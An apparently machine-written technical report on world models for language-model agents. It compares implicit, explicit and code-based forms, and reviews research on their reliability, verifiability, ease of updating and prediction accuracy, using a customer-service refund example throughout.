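# Implicit, explicit and code-based world models for language-model agents: reliability, verification and updating

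## What is a world model, and in what forms can a language-model agent have one?

A world model is whatever an agent uses to predict the effects of its actions. Control engineers and researchers in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from rewards) have long built such models so that a machine can compare actions before it takes one. Language-model agents now need them too. These agents are programs that run a large language model in a loop. The model reads the task and everything that has happened so far, issues a command to a website, database, terminal or game, reads the reply, and continues until the task is done.

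A language-model agent can have a world model in three forms. With an implicit world model, knowledge of the environment stays in the language model's weights, the numbers set by training, and shows only in the actions the agent chooses. With an explicit world model, the language model writes out predictions, mainly of the next state. With a code world model, it writes a program that computes the next state. Researchers don't all use these terms in the same way.

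### States, actions and what the agent can see

Suppose an online shop uses an agent for customer service. A customer who paid with a gift card wants a refund on a $40 order that arrived 20 days ago. The shop takes returns for 30 days and refunds gift-card purchases only as store credit. The agent has two tools, which are functions it can call, one to look up an order and one to issue a refund. This example follows the design of *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers, works under a written policy and reaches the company's database only through tools.

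The state is everything about the environment at a given moment that affects what happens next. Here that means the order's status, price, delivery date and payment method, and the customer's balance of store credit. An action is anything the agent can do, such as calling the refund tool or sending the customer a message. The transition function gives the next state from the current state and an action. In *Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models*, Hu and Shu (2023) write it as T(s′ | s, a), the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. For the refund tool, one outcome has nearly all the probability, because the database does the same thing every time. For a message to a customer, the probability is spread over many possible replies.

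The agent rarely sees the state itself. It gets an observation, such as a tool's reply or the customer's latest sentence. When observations leave out part of the state, the environment is partially observable. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) describes the hidden state in τ-bench as a snapshot of the database together with the customer's identity, preferences and progress through the conversation. Text games can also be partially observable. In ALFWorld, a game set in a household, the description of a room may omit what is in a closed drawer, though the contents affect what happens when the player opens it (Li, Wang and colleagues, *From Word to World*, 2025).

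An agent in this position has to work from its history of observations and actions. The textbook approach is to maintain a belief, which assigns a probability to each state the environment might be in. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, describes the classical way to update it. The agent first applies the transition function to the old belief to get a forecast, then uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the states that fit the new observation. For example, the shop agent might reasonably put 90% on a bank card and 10% on a gift card before it looks up the order and finds out which it was.

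A prediction can therefore be wrong because the agent lacks a rule or because it lacks a fact about the current situation. An agent that wrongly promises the customer a refund to a bank card may not know the store-credit rule, or it may know the rule but not have checked how the customer paid.

### World model, policy and environment

A policy chooses actions. Zhu defines it as a mapping from the interaction history and the task to a probability for each action. A world model predicts what would happen if the agent took a given action. The difference shows when the goal changes. If the customer decides to keep the goods after all, the right action changes and so must the policy's output, but the world model can stay as it is because the refund tool still works the same way.

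The policy and the world model need not be separate pieces of software. Zhu writes the joint probability of an action and the observation after it as π(a | h, g) × p(o′ | h, a, g), where h is the history, g the task and o′ the next observation. The first factor is the policy and the second is the world model. A language model trained on records that alternate observations and actions is trained on both tasks, because it must predict whichever comes next. This is one reason the word "implicit" is ambiguous. In a broad sense, any competent policy contains some kind of world model. Whether a particular agent's weights contain anything that should be called one has to be tested by experiment. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the world model as separate from the policy, which queries the model and acts on the answers. Under this definition, a weather emulator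 can be a good world model without an agent attached.

A world model is also distinct from the environment. Hu and Shu give the example of someone throwing a basketball, who may imagine it landing in one place and see it land in another. The two are easy to confuse in software, where the environment may itself be a few hundred lines of Python, as τ-bench's tools are. They differ in their role. A call to the shop's refund tool moves $40, but the agent can query a model of that tool many times without moving any money, and can ask about actions that would be too risky to take.

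### Planning inside a model

A planner is a procedure that tries out action sequences in a world model and picks one. To look more than one step ahead, it needs a rollout, a sequence of states produced by applying the model repeatedly to its own output. In the two-step sequence "refund, then refund again", the first step should mark the order as refunded and raise the store credit to $40. The second step starts from that predicted record, and a correct model predicts no change because there is nothing left to refund. A model that failed to update the order's status in the first step would apply the second refund and predict $80. Because an error in one field can cause further errors in later steps, many planners carry out only the first action of the best sequence, look at the real result, and plan again.

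Trying every sequence of actions quickly becomes impractical, since ten possible actions at each of eight steps give a hundred million sequences. Monte Carlo tree search, the most common planner in this literature, spends a limited budget on the sequences that look best so far. It grows a tree with the current state at the root and actions as branches. Each pass starts at the root and, at every node, takes the action with the highest value of Q(s, a) + c·√(ln N(s) / N(s, a)). Here Q(s, a) is the average result so far of taking action a in state s, N(s) is the number of visits to s, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried a in s, and c is a constant. The first term favours actions that have gone well, and the second favours actions tried less often. When the search reaches an untried action, the world model predicts the resulting state, which is added to the tree as a new node.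 The search then estimates how good that node is, often by simulating random actions to the end, and uses the result to update the averages and counts along the path. Once the budget runs out, the planner takes the action at the root with the most visits. A single decision can use thousands of predictions, so the time and compute needed for each one matter a lot.

### One refund, three forms

With an implicit world model, the shop agent reads the request, perhaps looks up the order, and calls the refund tool without ever stating what the tool will do. If it checks the payment method first, or avoids promising money back to a bank card, an observer may infer that its weights hold something about how refunds work. The agent's behavior is the only evidence available unless the observer examines the network's internals.

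With an explicit world model, the agent writes down the result it expects before it acts, for example that the order status will be "refunded", store credit will rise from $0 to $40, and no payment will go to the bank card. The language model still generates this prediction and might produce a different one on a second attempt, but the written prediction can be checked against the tool's actual reply. A planner can also use it. Hu and Shu describe a system called RAP that prompts one language model both to propose a step and to predict the state after it, and runs Monte Carlo tree search over the results. In a block-stacking puzzle, RAP writes out where every block stands after each move, whereas ordinary step-by-step prompting tends to list only the moves and drift into impossible positions.

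With a code world model the language model writes a function once, and the agent runs it as often as it likes:

```python
from copy import deepcopy

def next_state(state, action):
    order = state["order"]
    if action != "refund" or order["status"] != "delivered":
        return state                      # nothing to refund
    if order["days_since_delivery"] > 30:
        return state                      # too late
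    new = deepcopy(state)
    new["order"]["status"] = "refunded"
    if order["paid_with"] == "gift_card":
        new["store_credit"] += order["price"]
    else:
        new["paid_to_card"] += order["price"]
    return new
```

For this order, 20 is not more than 30, the payment method is a gift card, and the store credit rises by 40. The same input always gives the same output. The approach also saves a lot of computation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, gives speed as the motive for it, because calling a language model for every simulated step is very slow.

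A planner usually needs more than this one function. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) describes board and card game models with functions that apply an action, list the legal actions, identify the player to move, return the rewards and report what each player can see. Games with hidden cards are only partially observable, so they also need a function that samples a possible game history consistent with what a given player has observed.

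Written rules fall between predictions and programs. "If the customer paid with a gift card and the order is within 30 days, a refund adds the price to store credit" is a general statement about the shop, whereas a predicted record covers one case. An agent may receive such rules from its operator, as in τ-bench, or collect them from its own failures. The rules are easy to read and to correct, but when they sit in a prompt, the language model still has to apply them, and it can fail to. *LedgerAgent* (2026) traces a real case from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. A customer returning a tablet from an order paid for with a gift card wanted the $989.70 refund sent to a Mastercard. The retail policy allowed a refund only to the original payment method or to a gift card already on the customer's profile. The agent offered the Mastercard even though it had read the order, including the payment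 method. One trace can't show how often this happens.

### Where the next state gets computed

In *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of world models that work in text, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sort the ways of building one by where the transition takes place. It can happen in the language model's forward pass, the single run of the network from input to output that produces each piece of text, in which case the language model is the world model. Or it can happen in a program that the language model wrote, in which case the world model is the code together with whatever runs it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar contrast between using the language model to simulate the world and having it build a simulation.

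This test classifies most systems clearly. Written rules belong in between because they look like code but, like predictions, depend on the model's forward pass. They can easily change category, depending on what computes the transitions. For example, the Planning Domain Definition Language is a formal notation that planning researchers use to list the conditions and effects of each action. The language model computes the transitions if a file in this notation is pasted into its prompt, but a classical planning program can compute them from the same file.

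Some world models are hard to classify because a neural network writes its predictions in a structured format such as JSON or HTML. The survey classifies Code2World as code-based because it predicts an app's next screen by generating a web page, which a browser then renders. But the network has to write a new page for every step, so by the survey's own test, the transition seems to be computed in the forward pass, and the code is the format of the prediction.

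The survey's definition also excludes the shop agent that simply calls the tool, because Li and colleagues require a text world model to return a description of the next state in text. They discuss such agents separately, as cases in which training has built knowledge of the environment into the agent's own parameters. Some of these agents leave that knowledge implicit in their parameters, while others make it explicit by writing out their predictions as they reason, which is the distinction drawn above.

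### Two clashes of terminology

Some papers draw the line between implicit and explicit world models elsewhere. *From Word to World*, subtitled "Can Large Language Models be Implicit Text-based World Models?", trained language models on tens of thousands of recorded interactions to output the environment's next response. It calls the result an implicit next-state predictor, presumably because the environment's rules are stored in the weights and not written down. By the definitions above, the model is an explicit world model because it states its prediction, which the paper scores by exact match with the real response. The survey, which shares its first two authors with that paper, also puts trained predictors at the implicit end of a spectrum and programs at the explicit end. These papers classify world models by where the knowledge is stored, whereas this report classifies them by whether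 the agent commits itself to a prediction. Either usage makes sense, but a reader who confuses them will mistake evidence about stated predictions for evidence about agents that only act.

The term "code world model" is even more ambiguous, with three different meanings. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (Dainese, Alakuijala and Merler, 2024) uses it for Python programs that a language model writes and a planner runs. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) uses it in the same sense, for programs that encode the rules of board and card games. *CWM* (Meta's FAIR CodeGen team, 2025) uses it for a language model that is trained on records of programs running and predicts what code will do, which puts it on the forward-pass side of the survey's distinction. In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent maintains the state of a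 visual world in code, and a video model turns that state into pictures. This report uses the term only in the first sense.

### Reliability, verifiability and ease of updating

Claims that one form is "better" usually run together three properties that can come apart.

Reliability is how far the agent can trust the model's output. The simplest measure is one-step accuracy, the share of single transitions that the model predicts correctly. A stricter measure replays action sequences that an agent chose inside the world model in the real environment. *From Word to World* defines the consistency ratio as the success rate of those replays divided by the agent's success rate when it acts directly in the real environment. If an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks directly and its replayed sequences solve 40, the ratio is 0.8.

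Verifiability is how much anyone can establish about the model without watching the agent use it. A programmer can read the refund function, run it on old orders and compare its output with what the shop's database recorded. The programmer can also check stated predictions against those records, one case at a time, but has no general rule to read. An implicit model provides neither a rule to read nor predictions to check. Lehrach and colleagues list verifiability first among the advantages of code, but rightly note that avoiding illegal moves still depends on the program being correct.

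Verifiability and reliability are separate properties. If the refund function lacked its gift-card branch and the shop tested it on a hundred orders, all paid by bank card, it would pass every test and still send this customer's $40 to the wrong place. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) likewise argues that, in games, accuracy on randomly sampled play does not guarantee that a program is good enough to plan with. Conversely, a language model may predict refunds correctly for months without anyone being able to tell which rule it follows, or whether it follows one.

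Ease of updating is how little work it takes to correct a model after someone finds an error or the environment changes. If the shop cuts its return window from 30 days to 14, the order in the example is no longer refundable. Updating the program means changing one number, and updating a written rule means changing one word. Knowledge in the weights has no single place to edit. The operator can retrain the model or put the new window in the prompt, which amounts to adding a written rule and may not override what the model learned before. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, observe that real agents tend to have fragments of a world model scattered over weights, prompts, stored memories, tools and controller code, which makes the whole hard to inspect and update. Chu and colleagues go further and argue that a system can only revise the laws of its world model properly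 if it holds them in symbolic form. They defend this by analogy with physics, where Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations are compact and open to revision, but they have not tested it.

Code is harder to update when a new rule depends on something the program doesn't record. The one-number fix works because the program already records how long ago the order arrived. If the shop stops refunding opened goods, the function has no field for "opened", so someone has to extend the state, find out where the information comes from and rewrite the tests. A language model that reads the new policy in plain English needs no new field, though it may still fail to ask whether the customer has opened the box.

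## Do a language model's weights contain a usable model of the environment?

During pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Nobody gives it a transition function to learn, but much of the text describes what people did and what happened as a result, and predicting those descriptions well takes some knowledge of how the world responds. For example, a complaint that begins "I'd paid with a gift card, so the refund came as" is more likely to continue with "store credit" than with "cash". So ordinary text, like the agent records in the previous section, gives the model practice both at choosing actions and at predicting their consequences. Zhu adds that the model also learns to infer the cause of a change when the text gives a before and an after and then explains what someone did in between.

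Training therefore rewards a world model, but doesn't guarantee one. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) study environments with a finite number of states and fixed rules. They prove that a model has recovered the rules completely if it gets the set of possible next tokens exactly right in every state. But a model can get these sets almost right without any information about the state. Their example is a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and always gives each column a probability of one in seven proposes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are hardly ever full.

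Researchers therefore look for a world model in other ways. They can try to read the state of the environment from the network's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes an input. They can change those activations and see whether the model's behavior changes accordingly. They can also check whether the model's outputs are consistent with one another, without examining the activations.

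### Othello-GPT

Much of the debate goes back to *Emergent World Representations* (2023), in which Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model, now known as Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in games of Othello. In this board game, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board and flipping each other's. The training data contained only lists of moves, without the board or the rules.

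The researchers then trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a network's activations as input and predict some fact about the environment, in this case what is on each square. The probes could recover the board from the activations, although the network's training data had never described it.

A successful probe shows that the information can be read from the network's activations, but the network may not use it to choose moves. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, also note that because researchers train a probe on labelled examples, the world model could be in the network, in the probe or in the two jointly. The Othello-GPT team addressed both concerns by altering the activations to encode a slightly different board, for instance one with a disc's color flipped. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

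Richens and colleagues think this kind of evidence risks being circular, because expecting sensible behavior after an intervention already assumes that the agent has a causal model. That seems too harsh in this case. The altered activations could easily have produced nonsense, so it is informative that they mostly didn't. A more serious limit is that a probe for the current board tests only for the state, while a world model in the sense used here also needs the transition function.

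### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues used the third method. They took pickup and drop-off points from real taxi rides in Manhattan, generated routes between them on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and wrote each route as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next direction. One model was trained on shortest paths, another on random walks, and a third on "noisy" shortest paths, which were computed after randomly changing the length of each street to imitate traffic.

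All three models did very well by the usual measures. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and a probe could recover the current intersection more than 90% of the time. The shortest-path model found the true shortest route for 97% of new origin-destination pairs.

The team's own tests assume that if two routes lead to the same intersection and the taxi has the same destination, the same continuations should be possible from there. The compression test takes two such routes and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two routes that end in different states and checks whether the model can identify which continuations are possible from one but not the other. To see whether the test results mattered in practice, the team also forced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's chosen direction with another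 legal one and let it continue.

| Training routes | Probe recovers intersection | Compression precision | Distinction recall | Valid trips, no detours | Valid trips, 1% detours | Valid trips, 10% detours | Valid trips, 50% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

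At a 1% detour rate, about 30% of trips failed. The shortest-path training routes average about 40 tokens, so if the test trips are similar in length, only about a third of them would include a detour. A single detour was therefore probably enough to make most of those trips fail.

The researchers also tried to reconstruct the street map implied by each model's routes. Even for the random-walk model, the map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. Occasional random errors alone don't explain this, because when the researchers added such errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model made them, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one.

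The same pattern appeared in Othello. A model trained on championship games did badly on both tests and failed immediately when researchers forced unusual moves. A model trained on synthetic games did well on both tests and played almost perfectly whichever moves were forced. The two models had scored nearly the same on next-token prediction and probes.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied inductive bias, the assumptions a model falls back on when it has little data. They gave a trained model a small amount of data from a new task with the same underlying laws and looked at how it generalized. Models that had learned to predict orbits did not apply Newtonian mechanics when the researchers adapted them to other physics problems. They behaved as if they had learned task-specific shortcuts.

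These results may not fully apply to the language models that people use as agents, because the taxi and Othello models were small and trained on one narrow kind of sequence. The compression test is also strict. In the main results, any continuation to which the model gives more than a 1% probability counts as allowed, and one mismatch between two routes is enough to fail the pair. Vafa and colleagues also tested general-purpose language models, on puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. The best compression score among the eight models was 0.53. But those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

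Perhaps the most useful reply to the incoherence findings is that, in the same experiments, next-token training produced a fairly coherent model when the sequences included many moves that no expert would make. That model, trained on random walks, also had the most data, with 91 million routes against 2.9 million shortest paths, so its coherence can't be credited to variety alone. But more data and a larger model don't seem to be enough either, because the noisy shortest-path model had 31 million routes and the same 1.5 billion parameters as the random-walk model, and handled detours no better than the small model trained on 2.9 million shortest paths.

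### Can an agent be competent without a world model?

Richens and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent's behavior can be only so intelligent without an internal representation of the world. Their result qualifies the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behavior could come from acting and perceiving without any internal representation.

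The analysis assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that every state is reachable from every other, that the transition probabilities stay fixed and that the agent sees the full state. The agent takes a goal and a history and always gives the same action for the same input. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals to reach in order, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth is the length of the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate δ, meaning that on every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have. The analysis assumes nothing about the agent's architecture or training.

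The proof shows how to recover the transition function from the agent's choices alone. Suppose the shop's order-lookup tool sometimes times out. Someone can estimate how often by giving the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can press button A and then get at most k time-outs in 20 lookups, or press button B and then get more than k. The agent can't influence the time-outs, so it can only pick the likelier outcome. If the tool times out 35% of the time, the chance of more than 6 time-outs is 58% and the chance of more than 7 is 40%. A competent agent therefore presses B when k is 6 and A when k is 7. This switch puts the estimate between 6/20 and 7/20, or 30% to 35%. Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives the whole transition function.

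If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate, the theorem gives

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with a probability of 20%, the error is at most about 6 percentage points if the agent has δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 101, but it could be 19 points at depth 11. An agent with δ = 0.9, which may achieve only a tenth of the best possible success rate, needs goals of depth 901 for the same 6-point limit. So even an agent that fails most of the time must have learned an accurate model, provided it achieves at least that success rate on deep enough goals. But for a transition with a probability of 0.1%, the first agent's error at depth 101 could be as large as 0.47 points, nearly five times the probability itself. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's standard without having an accurate estimate of how often a tool fails, if failures are rare.

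The theorem does not apply to agents that optimize only for the next step. Richens and colleagues construct such an agent that is optimal for every immediate goal and whose policy is compatible with any transition probabilities.

The paper also reports an experiment in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents were trained on progressively longer records of random behavior, and a world model was extracted from each agent. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about δ. The average error of the extracted model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

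Two of the assumptions don't fit language-model agents, which see only part of the state and often sample their actions from a distribution. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both. Randomness reduces accuracy somewhat and requires δ to be below one half, because otherwise the agent could answer every either-or goal by tossing a coin. The paper also shows that, for deterministic agents in fully observed environments, goals with only two alternatives are enough, so the agent has to be competent at far fewer things.

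Cifuentes points out that the extension to partial observability has limits. His goals refer to the hidden state, so an agent can reach one without knowing it has. The best strategy after the first action is mostly to move at random, which works only because there is no penalty for taking a long time. With one, the result might be false. If the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, an agent can act optimally without knowing the underlying environment.

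Other gaps remain in applying the theorem to an agent like the one in the shop. Many of the agent's actions are irreversible, so some states can't be reached from others. No one has shown that the agent has a low failure rate on every either-or goal in the required family. The theorem also proves only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

The theorem and the taxi results are also compatible. A taxi model's only kind of goal is to end up at a given intersection. Such goals have a depth of one, where the error bound is trivial. The shortest-path model could therefore be excellent at its task without a coherent map, as the taxi results showed. Whether a language model's weights contain a usable world model therefore depends a lot on how varied its reachable goals are.

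### Training the dynamics into the policy

If ordinary training leaves gaps, one remedy is to train the agent on the consequences of its actions. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) start from expert demonstrations, which record what an expert did in each state but not what other actions would have led to. They have the agent propose several alternative actions in each state, carry them out and record the results, such as an error message after entering an invalid date on a flight-booking site. The agent learns to predict each result from the state and the action, a step the team calls implicit world modeling. The same weights are then trained on the expert's actions in the usual way. Once deployed, the agent chooses actions without stating predictions.

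This method beat training on demonstrations alone in all 24 cases, which covered three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on eight benchmarks. The size of the gain varied a lot. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, success rose from 41.8% to 60.2% for the smallest model. On τ-bench it rose from 35.9% to 40.8% for the largest, and on a set of harder web tasks only from 4.9% to 8.5%. In ALFWorld, the household game, the largest model gained 5.4 percentage points on familiar kinds of task but 14.8 points, from 63.3% to 78.1%, on a set designed to differ from the training data. This fits the taxi results, where experience of non-expert moves helped a model recover from the unexpected.

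One comparison suggests that the gain comes from learning the dynamics. The 8-billion-parameter model reached 58.6% on WebShop when trained to predict the results of alternative actions, 53.1% when trained to prefer the expert's action over the same alternatives without seeing their results, and 47.3% when trained on demonstrations alone. But a higher success rate doesn't show that the model's knowledge is coherent in Vafa's sense, and just having read more of the shop's pages might also help. Knowledge of dynamics also wasn't always what the agents lacked most. On a travel-planning benchmark with many constraints, the same model reached 25.0% with implicit world modeling but 32.2% when it learned from written explanations of why the expert's action was better.

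Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, go further and train a 2-billion-parameter model to write out a forecast before it acts, with a percentage for how likely its plan is to succeed. By the definitions used here that makes it an explicit world model, though it lives in the same weights as the policy. Their training has three stages:

1. The model trains on a very large set of recorded agent runs, into which the researchers have inserted summaries of what happened later in each run. Another language model supplies rough estimates of the chance of success.
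2. A smaller set of examples teaches the model to write its forecasts in a fixed format.
3. In reinforcement learning, the model earns rewards for solving the task, for naming milestones that then really occur, and for giving probabilities that match the outcomes.

The first stage mattered most for producing genuine forecasts. Without it, the model learned to write text that looked like a forecast but had little connection with what followed, a problem the paper calls the format-capability gap. On seven question-answering benchmarks that require search, teaching the format without the first stage gave a slightly lower average score than ordinary training (37.4 versus 38.2). With the first stage, teaching the format raised the average from 39.9 to 41.8.

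After reinforcement learning, the full method averaged 50.6 on search, compared with 48.4 for a version of the early-experience recipe and 46.1 for ordinary training. On competition mathematics, the averages were 29.5%, 28.6% and 28.0%, and most of that difference could be noise. For a model that wrote no forecasts, the first stage raised the average from 38.2 to 39.9 before reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, that model scored 45.2 on search, slightly below ordinary training. Only models that wrote out forecasts still benefited from the first stage on search. But in the early-experience study, agents that wrote no forecasts stayed ahead after reinforcement learning. The two studies differ in too many ways to explain why their results disagree.

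### What an agent gains and loses by keeping its world model in the weights

The practical argument for an implicit world model is that it reduces computation. A planner with a separate simulator must query it for every imagined state, whereas an agent that has learned the dynamics during training just produces its next action. Zhang, Chen and colleagues give this as one reason for their design. Part of the saving is lost when the model writes out forecasts, as it does in *Internalizing the Future*.

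Another advantage is coverage, because a pre-trained model has been trained on text about refunds, locked drawers, train timetables and many other things that nobody would think to put into a program for one shop. Its knowledge of any of them may be patchy or out of date, but an agent can still use that knowledge in a situation that no one planned for.

A separate simulator can also fail to match the agent that uses it. A simulator trained on one agent's behavior may make wrong predictions when another agent consults it about actions it has rarely seen. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues cite this mismatch and the extra computation as drawbacks of systems that simulate websites for a web agent. Using one set of weights for both reduces the mismatch but doesn't make the forecasts accurate. The format-capability gap shows that a model can learn to write plausible forecasts without being able to predict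 what will happen.

The main argument against relying on an implicit world model is that it is hard to verify. Upreti and colleagues point out that when an agent performs badly, an external world model gives developers a specific object to inspect. In an implicit model, the same parameters hold the world knowledge and the policy, so developers can't easily tell whether the agent has a rule wrong or has it right but ignored it.

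Probes are limited because the researcher usually has to decide in advance what to look for, and a probe that works for one agent in one environment may need retraining when either changes. Richens and colleagues suggest using their extraction method instead, since it needs no access to the weights and recovers the dynamics as well as the state. They see it as a possible safety tool because the extracted model should get more accurate as agents become more capable. But a full extraction in their test environment, which has up to 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, would take up to 100,000 queries at 50 either-or goals per combination. They leave scalable versions of the method to future work, and a shop with a few thousand orders has far more states than their test environment.

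## How accurate are the states that a language model predicts?

An explicit world model outputs its predictions, so researchers can compare them directly with what the environment does. Accuracy measured this way ranges from 0% to more than 99%. Most of the spread seems to come from whether the model was trained on the environment, how much of the state it can observe, and what researchers accept as a correct prediction.

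### Full states, changes and training methods

A predictor is a language model used as a world model. It receives a history and an action and writes the next state or observation. In full-state prediction, it writes the whole state. For the $40 refund, that includes the order's price and delivery date, which the refund doesn't change. In change prediction, it writes only the differences: the status becomes "refunded" and the store credit rises by $40.

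Predicting only what changes saves a lot of text on web pages, where a full description can run to thousands of tokens but a click alters only a few elements. Li and colleagues therefore favor this method in their survey for comparing possible next actions on a website. They favor predicting full states for text games and short program outputs, where each step of a rollout needs a complete state to start from. Some systems predict the change and then apply it to the old page to get the full new one.

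The easiest way to get a predictor is to prompt an existing language model, perhaps with a few example transitions. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights on recorded transitions so that it gives a higher probability to the response the environment produced. In reinforcement learning, the model generates several predictions for the same case, a scoring rule compares each with the real outcome, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

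The recorded transitions usually come from agents acting in the real environment. The survey also describes Simia, a system in which a language model simulates the user, the agent and the environment. Simia produced more than 90,000 transitions without using a real environment. Such data is easy to produce, but a predictor trained on it presumably learns the language model's mistakes too.

### When is a prediction correct?

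The simplest rule is exact match, which accepts a prediction only if it is identical to the recorded response. This works well for database records, where a one-character difference can matter, as between $40 and $400. It works poorly for prose, because different words can describe the same state. If the recorded response is "You open the drawer. It is empty", exact match rejects "The drawer is now open and contains nothing". Similarly, when the shop agent tells the customer that the refund will come as store credit, the customer could plausibly reply in many ways, but exact match accepts only the recorded reply.

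Looser measures can give a wrong prediction a high score. Word overlap can be high even if one crucial word is wrong. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings end up close together, but *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) notes that a missing or incorrect field in a structured record may barely change the distance. A second language model can judge whether two states are equivalent, but it can also be wrong. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the reader knows how the states were compared.

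### GPT-4 and the product rule

In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) avoided most of the wording problem by writing each state as a structured record. Their dataset, ByteSized32-State-Prediction, contains 76,369 transitions from 31 text games about everyday science, and they tested GPT-4 on 2,954 of them. GPT-4 received the true current state, the action and, in most conditions, the rules of the game.

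GPT-4 correctly predicted at most 59.9% of transitions where something changed, a figure it reached when predicting the full state with rules written by a human expert. Under the same rules, predicting only the changes lowered that figure to 51.6% but raised accuracy on transitions where nothing changed from 63.5% to 73.9%. GPT-4 correctly predicted at most 77.1% of the changes an action causes directly, such as a tap turning on, but only 49.7% of those the environment then produces by itself, such as water filling the cup below the tap. Its errors were concentrated on properties that require arithmetic, common sense or scientific knowledge, such as temperature.

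GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these scores are mainly of historical interest, but the argument that Wang and colleagues built on them is still useful. If a predictor gets each step right with probability p, it gets n steps in a row right with probability pⁿ. For GPT-4, 0.599¹⁰ is about 0.006, so fewer than 1% of ten-step rollouts would be free of errors. The table also applies the rule to two higher accuracies, close to what fine-tuned predictors have reached in a simulated shop and in simple text games.

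| One-step accuracy | All correct after 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59.9% | 7.7% | 0.6% | 0.004% |
| 79% | 31% | 9.5% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Small differences in one-step accuracy matter a lot over long rollouts. A predictor needs a one-step accuracy of about 93% to have an even chance of predicting ten steps in a row correctly.

The rule assumes that errors are independent, so that a mistake at one step does not change the chance of a mistake at the next. Treating the result as the chance that a rollout is useful also assumes that any error makes the rollout useless. Neither assumption is safe. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the true state before every prediction, whereas in a rollout an early mistake can cause later ones. Rollout drift, the growing gap between a rollout and reality, can therefore be worse than the rule implies. It can also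 be milder, because if most errors occur in a few difficult tasks, rollouts in the other tasks may contain none. Many errors are also harmless, such as a wrong price on a product that the agent never considers.

### Five environments and three ways of making a predictor

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested single steps and whole rollouts in five environments. ALFWorld is a household game, WebShop is an online shop, SciWorld stages elementary science experiments in text, TextWorld generates text adventures, and StableToolBench covers calls to a wide range of online tools.

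To get training data, the team had GPT-4o act in the environments and kept both its successes and failures. This gave 40,000 trajectories, or recorded runs, for each of the three text games and 70,000 for WebShop. For StableToolBench, the team used 160,000 public examples, each with a single tool call. They fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and compared them with larger models that they only prompted. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched both the next observation and the signal for whether the task was complete.

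| Predictor | ALFWorld | SciWorld | TextWorld | WebShop | StableToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no examples | 35.1% | 13.1% | 9.2% | 46.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67.1% | 49.4% | 44.3% | 65.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 64.7% | 56.8% | 17.7% | 58.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77.0% | 73.1% | 49.1% | 56.7% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 99.9% | 98.6% | 70.6% | 79.1% | 48.9% |
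| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 99.7% | 98.6% | 70.5% | 77.2% | 49.3% |

The researchers take the gains from three examples as a sign that language models already have latent knowledge of these environments and adapt it quickly, which may be partly right. The examples also show the model how the environment phrases its replies, and three transitions can't teach it much science. GPT-5's score on SciWorld nearly quadrupled with the examples. Without them, it did worse on ALFWorld than the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, which scored 45.2%. Both results make more sense if exact match partly measured wording. On StableToolBench, the fine-tuned models matched about half of the responses exactly, but their word-overlap score was 79%.

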